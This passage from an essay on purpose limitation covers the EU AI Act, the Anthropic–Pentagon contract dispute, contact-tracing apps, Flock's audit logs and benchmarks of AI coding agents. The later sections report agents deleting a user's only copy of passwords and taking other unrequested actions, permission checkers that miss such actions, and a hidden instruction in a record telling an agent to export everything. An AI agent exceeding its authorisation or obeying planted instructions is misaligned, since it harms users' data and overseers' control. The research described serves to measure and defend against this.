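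Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, which ties a model to the purpose of its training data, is much stricter than the Act. Their example of the hospital and the insurer shows the difference. If the insurer used the depression detector to price health insurance, Annex III would make that use high-risk, and the insurer would have to test and document it. The insurer could then go ahead if no other law prohibited it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would forbid this use, however accurate the detector was, because the patients gave their voice recordings for their treatment.

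The main question under the Act is therefore whether someone has validated the new use, while Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier ask who was entitled to authorise it. Their question is better when the training data come from people who had to trust whoever collected the data. Even if the rule cannot cover a general language model, it could apply when someone trains that model further on a particular set of records. For example, a hospital that adapted a general model to its patients' notes could limit the adapted version to patient care without restricting the original.

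### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For these systems, a supplier's own terms may be the only written limit on purpose apart from general law. A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested how far such terms can limit use.

Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the US Defense Department's classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. The terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 26 February. The next day President Trump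 told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems.

The department said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, and that the exclusions therefore protected nobody. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations could go ahead. It argued that commanders cannot depend on a supplier's consent in a crisis, and that elected officials, unlike a company, answer for their decisions.

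Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He added that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exclusions had not yet delayed any mission.

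Both sides had a point. It is uncomfortable for a company to set limits on an elected government, but a limit of "any lawful use" changes whenever the law does, and Eurodac's lawful purposes grew from one to ten. The German constitutional court refused to rely on police restraint when it judged the laws of Hesse and Hamburg, and the department was asking Anthropic to rely on something similar. If the department really had no plans for either use, it would have given up little beyond the principle by agreeing to the exclusions.

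Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, and noted that the department could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over military technology during an armed conflict. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

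Therefore, in April 2026 the department could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while the Californian order protected the company's other federal work. Both rulings were provisional, and later decisions may have changed this legal situation.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic could enforce its exclusions, because the company had not accused the department of breaking them. The dispute was about what a customer may do to a supplier that insists on its terms. Anthropic could refuse to supply a model for the two uses, but it could not stop the department from buying another company's model. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on the same day as the president's order. It said its contract contained similar limits, and after criticism added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

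### Whether suppliers enforce their terms

The best evidence of enforcement against a government customer comes from Microsoft. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, investigated and in September cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. It acted because of the reporting, and said it had not read the customer's data. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy will often learn how they use its services only after others do.

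AI companies more often act against individual accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its policies, including fraudsters, hackers and covert propaganda operations. These cases show that the company finds some abuse, but they provide little evidence about drift, because a scam operation leaves a recognisable pattern, while an official's use of AI to rank housing applicants looks like ordinary office work. OpenAI's policies forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and migration without human review, but there seems to be no public count of customers it has stopped for doing so.

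*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* found in 2024 that model developers had suspended accounts to enforce their terms of use, but none had sought damages or an injunction. The paper also gave reasons to doubt that such claims would succeed, partly because copyright may not protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Weak legal protection matters most for models that anyone can download. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account, but it has no technical way to stop a customer who has a copy of the weights from using them.

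## Technical limits on use

Terms of use only forbid a use, and someone then has to notice a breach and act on it. Technical controls can do more. The strongest make a use impossible because the necessary data do not exist. Others block certain requests, which works only if the software can distinguish forbidden requests from permitted ones. The weakest log what people did and depend on someone reading the log.

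Software can block the use of records very reliably while the block is in place, as Eurodac did with refugees' records. But lawmakers could end the blocking because the records were still stored, whereas data that was never collected can't be made available later.

### Three contact-tracing apps

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used phone apps to find people who had been close to someone infected, which is information detectives often want too. Three of these apps each stored it differently, so comparing them is something like a natural experiment.

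Singapore's TraceTogether ran on phones and small tokens that recorded nearby devices by Bluetooth. The responsible minister told parliament that the record stayed encrypted on the device, contained no locations and was deleted after 25 days (Balakrishnan 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). Users who tested positive gave their records to the health authorities, who could work out whom they had met.

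In June 2020 the Singaporean minister Balakrishnan promised that TraceTogether data would be used "purely for contact tracing, period", according to MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*. On 4 January 2021 another minister, Tan (2021), told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he had not thought of the code when he made his promise. Police could order someone to hand over a phone or token, and CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* reports that they had already used the data in a murder case.

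Police could therefore access the data from the start, and the 2021 law narrowed that power. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from the government's digital ministry (MDDI), describes a bill that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for officials who misused the data. By February 2024, the government had deleted all the data except those from a May 2020 murder case. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) explains that police will keep these indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

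The German app Luca replaced the paper lists on which restaurant guests had to leave their contact details. Guests scanned a code on arrival, and Luca encrypted and stored their details. According to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022), the health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could decrypt them, and the developer routinely turned down police requests.

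In November 2021, a man suffered a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office, not the developer, for data from a Covid tracing app. The office reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant, and police contacted 21 potential witnesses (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). The encryption worked as designed, but both parties who could unlock the data did so.

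Prosecutors first conceded that they had lacked a sufficient legal basis for accessing the Luca app data (Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, *Luca-App*, 2022), and Rhineland-Palatinate's data protection commissioner opened proceedings. In March 2022, however, a more senior prosecutor's office found the access lawful. The state's justice ministry reported this finding to parliament but would explain the reasons only in a confidential session (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022). In the state's other cases, investigators had used paper lists. The senior office approved their use for two attempted killings and a gang theft, but not for a sexual insult to a waitress.

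The Corona-Warn-App, Germany's official warning app, ran at the same time under the same law. It used an interface that Apple and Google had built into their phones:

1. Each phone broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes, and stored the codes it received from phones nearby.
2. A user who tested positive could choose to upload the keys behind their own phone's codes. No names went with them.
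3. Every other phone regularly downloaded these keys and checked them against its own stored codes.
4. If enough of them matched, the phone warned its owner. Neither the server nor the health office learned who had met whom.

| | TraceTogether | Luca | Corona-Warn-App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Nearby devices | Contact details, venue and times | Random codes from nearby phones |
| Who could link a record to a name | Health authorities | Health office, with the venue's agreement | No authority |
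| What police obtained | Data for a murder case | 21 potential witnesses | No contact record existed to request |

The Corona-Warn-App was protected from misuse mainly because no authority could turn its codes into names. 9to5Mac (2022) instead credits the Apple and Google interface's lack of location tracking, which it says prevented the kind of misuse police had made of Luca. TraceTogether did not track locations either, and it stored data on people's own devices, but these safeguards are not enough if police can demand the device and officials can read its data.

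The comparison covers only three apps, and it is unclear how often police would have asked for the Corona-Warn-App's data if there had been any. The apps also did different jobs. Health offices could use Luca to phone the guests of a particular restaurant, while the Corona-Warn-App left it to users to act on a warning. Singapore credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average time for tracing contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

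For a time this advantage mattered less in Germany. In January 2022 Bavaria announced that it would rely on the Corona-Warn-App because the Omicron variant was spreading too fast for health offices to trace individuals (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Bayern setzt künftig auf anonymisierte Corona-Kontaktverfolgung*, 2022). Two months later Rhineland-Palatinate's justice minister told parliament that people no longer needed to fear misuse of contact data because venues had stopped collecting it.

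Luca's shared lock was a compromise between a central list and no list. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement in China's new identity system for AI agents. One government agency knows who a person is and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can name an agent's owner alone. The paper acknowledges that a state able to compel both agencies can combine their records. Splitting the information stops an official from acting alone and leaves a record, but the Mainz case suggests it may achieve little when both holders want to help.

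### Making every query declare a purpose

When data have to be held centrally, as Eurodac's do, software can check the purpose of each query. In *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed databases that store personal data along with the purposes for which an organisation collected them, who may receive them and how long it may keep them. Byun, Bertino and Li worked out a precise version in 2005, called purpose-based access control.

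Suppose an asylum office arranges the purposes for using its files in a tree, with "any use" at the top and "asylum" and "policing" below it. The "asylum" branch contains "allocating claims", "housing" and "research", and the "policing" branch contains "burglary". One woman's record lists "asylum" as its allowed purpose and "research" as its prohibited purpose.

1. A caseworker searches for everyone who entered through Italy, and declares the purpose "allocating claims".
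2. The software checks that people in her role may declare this purpose.
3. It then compares the purpose with the labels on each record. Let *A*↓ be the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree, and let *P*↕ be the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. A declared purpose *p* passes if *p* ∈ *A*↓ and *p* ∉ *P*↕.
4. "Allocating claims" is below "asylum" and is neither above nor below "research", so the caseworker sees the woman's record. The software leaves out any record that fails the test.

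A detective who declared "burglary" would not see the woman's record, because "burglary" is not a sub-purpose of "asylum". A caseworker who declared only "asylum" would not see it either, because that purpose includes research, which her record does not allow. The rule therefore favors precise purposes over broad ones, unlike many written privacy policies.

The first step is the weak point because the software can check the declared purpose but not the real one. Role checks stop the detective from declaring "allocating claims" herself, but they do not stop a caseworker from running the search for her. Something similar reportedly happened in Mainz, where the health office was entitled to trace infections and handled a police inquiry as if it were an infection. The labels also restrict only people who cannot edit them. If the office had stored its files this way and a new law had added "policing"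 to the allowed purposes, a database administrator could have relabelled every old record in an afternoon.

Agrawal and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and proposed a further component that would compare each query with the usual pattern for that user and purpose and flag unusual ones.

### Reason fields and audit logs

The American number-plate network Flock has relied on a simpler control, in which officers type a reason for each search and the system logs it. The logs exposed the searches for immigration authorities because many officers had stated their reasons honestly, but only after the searches had taken place. Officers are also less likely to enter honest reasons once they know that outsiders will read them.

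Flock then turned some of its records into barriers. In a letter to Californian agencies, Colwell, in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, explained that a search containing a blocked keyword would return nothing, and that from December 2025 officers had to choose an offence type from a fixed list. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced further changes on 13 August:

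- Officers must enter a code from their records system that ties each search to a case. The system flags emergency overrides for review, Fortune (2026) reports.
- Software reviews all searches for abnormal patterns and locks out the user until the agency has investigated.
- Each agency can choose the types of offence for which outside agencies may search its data.
- The default storage period falls from 30 days to seven.

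The automatic review had been voluntary, and only about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers used it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The review tool looks for signs of misuse, such as an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. In the week of the announcement, a sheriff's office in Georgia arrested three former deputies accused of tracking people they had personal relationships with, and the sheriff credited the tool, Kantra (2026) reports. All police customers must adopt the new controls by the end of 2026.

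These changes address misuse by individuals better than purpose drift. A deputy's searches for a former partner stand out from those of colleagues. If a whole department runs searches on behalf of immigration authorities, the searches look normal, and the supervisor who reviews the alerts may have ordered them. A case code proves that a case exists, but not that the plate is related to it.

The choice of offence types is more relevant, because a town can now refuse outside searches for immigration offences. But like purpose-based access control, it depends on users entering the true reason for a search. The Record wrote that it was unclear what would stop an officer from lying about it. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote in a blog post that an earlier requirement to state a purpose had failed because users easily got around it.

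Outside auditors are better placed to notice drift, but they now see less. Flock Safety lets agencies remove the search reason and case number from the logs they export for public oversight. *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, published by Have I Been Flocked, an activist site that collects the logs, shows a typical public entry containing an identifier, a time, the number 6050 and the reason "invest". The site says that a police department checking who searched its cameras sees little more than this and the other agency's name, and would have to phone that agency to ask what the search was about. With some 6,000 agencies on the network, few departments are likely to call. The company had grounds to hide officers' names and plate numbers, which are sensitive, but it could have kept the stated reasons visible.

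Of these changes, only the shorter storage period makes a search impossible. Its effect is modest, since Flock says about 90% of searches already happen within a week of the data's collection. Agencies can also choose a longer period, and data tied to a case number stay available, as the ACLU points out.

### Restricting a general model to one task

A fingerprint matcher needs no rule against writing letters because it cannot write them, but a general-purpose model can write letters, rank tenants and summarise medical notes. Organisations that want such a model to do only one job can train or instruct it to decline other requests, or put a separate filter in front of it. The model keeps its other abilities under all of these methods. Each method can fail by letting through a request outside the task (a miss) or by refusing one inside it (a false block). Both error rates are needed to judge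 a method, because a model that refused every request would have no misses.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 openly available language models specific jobs and scored them on whether they answered requests within the job and refused requests outside it. Even the best model scored just under 80%, and the Llama 3 family scored about 24%. Reminding the models of their job in the prompt improved the results considerably. Newer models may do better, but a city council that uses a one-line instruction to restrict a chatbot to rubbish collection should not assume that the chatbot will keep to that topic.

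Filters have a similar trade-off. The most recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that do programming work on a user's computer.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

The same controls apply to purpose drift and to agents that exceed their instructions, although the latter is not an example of purpose drift. Researchers have measured these controls more thoroughly in agents than in any police database.

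*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks in which an agent might do more than the user wanted. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

The paper's best-known result is that the rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 tasks) when the researchers removed a statement of what the user had authorised. These 76 tasks were separate from the 500, and each had two versions that differed only in the statement. The researchers gave them to Anthropic's agent Claude Code running a Chinese model, GLM-4.6. With two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8%.

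In the main benchmark, where the wording, files and other features also varied, the effect for the same agent and model shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The researchers treat the 17.1% as an upper bound for a sensitive group of tasks. An automatic judge counted the violations. A human check of 50 runs confirmed only about three quarters of the violations it had flagged, and all the disagreements were in one type of task. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat lower.

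The choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 took unrequested actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask the user before continuing. OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than the other products, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. Because users who are away from the keyboard cannot answer questions, companies have added automatic permission checkers, usually a second model that approves or blocks each action.

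*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Given users' original requests, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised ones. The researchers then resubmitted the same actions after adding one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, for example only the user's own files in the test environment.

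| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the 54% to 93% because the checkers do not always make the same decision twice. Both error rates fell because the checkers had lacked the rules they needed. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the user's authority, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have applied it. Stronger models did not solve this problem. Misses fell sharply for one product, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. Its false blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

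When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no action outside it in 384 runs. This is encouraging, but the researchers took complete and correct scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users will forget details. The study also used deliberately ambiguous tasks, and no one tried to deceive the checkers.

Stating the scope did not remove every error. In one test of Codex, the checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its written explanations for 15 of those described the action as reversible, limited or small. Officials have similarly justified new database searches by arguing that each one does little harm.

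Another approach is to take tools away from the model that plans the work. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allowed the planning model only to describe each step, while a second model decided what the user had authorised and wrote the command. Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of 96 runs, as often as when the second model only reviewed commands, because the second model could not see which files or jobs the user meant.

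### Tying an agent's tools to the request

Two of the same researchers, Zhu and Wang, proposed a stricter design in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026). Organisations often give an agent broad access because it helps with many kinds of work, but each request, such as summarising this month's records, needs only a little of that access.

1. A server turns the request into a temporary certificate that allows reading and summarising this month's records, and nothing else.
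2. The server hides the tools that the certificate does not cover, such as the one for exporting data.
3. The agent proposes an action, and the server checks it against the certificate and the organisation's fixed access rules.
4. If the action fits, the server allows it, or holds it as a draft for a person to approve if it is risky. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user to clarify.

If a record contains a hidden instruction to export everything, the agent may try to obey it, but the instruction cannot change the certificate, which depends only on the user's words.

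In 198 trials with ambiguous or hostile tasks, the system took no unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts that a tired reviewer might have approved. It completed none of 108 harmless tasks without review, and produced a usable draft for only 36. Applying stricter checks to the same records afterwards would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the usable ones from 36 to 15. The main difficulty was writing the certificate. The models identified the general kind of task in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%.

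Purpose-based access control relies on whoever runs a query to declare its purpose. Zhu and Wang's server instead takes the purpose from the user's request, so the user can give an agent a new purpose but the agent cannot give itself one. If a housing officer asks the council's rubbish-collection chatbot to rank applicants for flats, the server will write a certificate for ranking applicants. The request fails only if the council's fixed rules give the chatbot no access to housing files, because a certificate can only narrow the access those rules allow.

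Whoever writes those rules therefore decides whether the system can drift. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on controlling what agents can do and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes the rules' author is honest. Honest authors also make mistakes. One of the papers examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published by programmers and found that at least 69% failed to block what they were meant to block. The council would do better to list the few files its chatbot needs than to list everything it must not touch.
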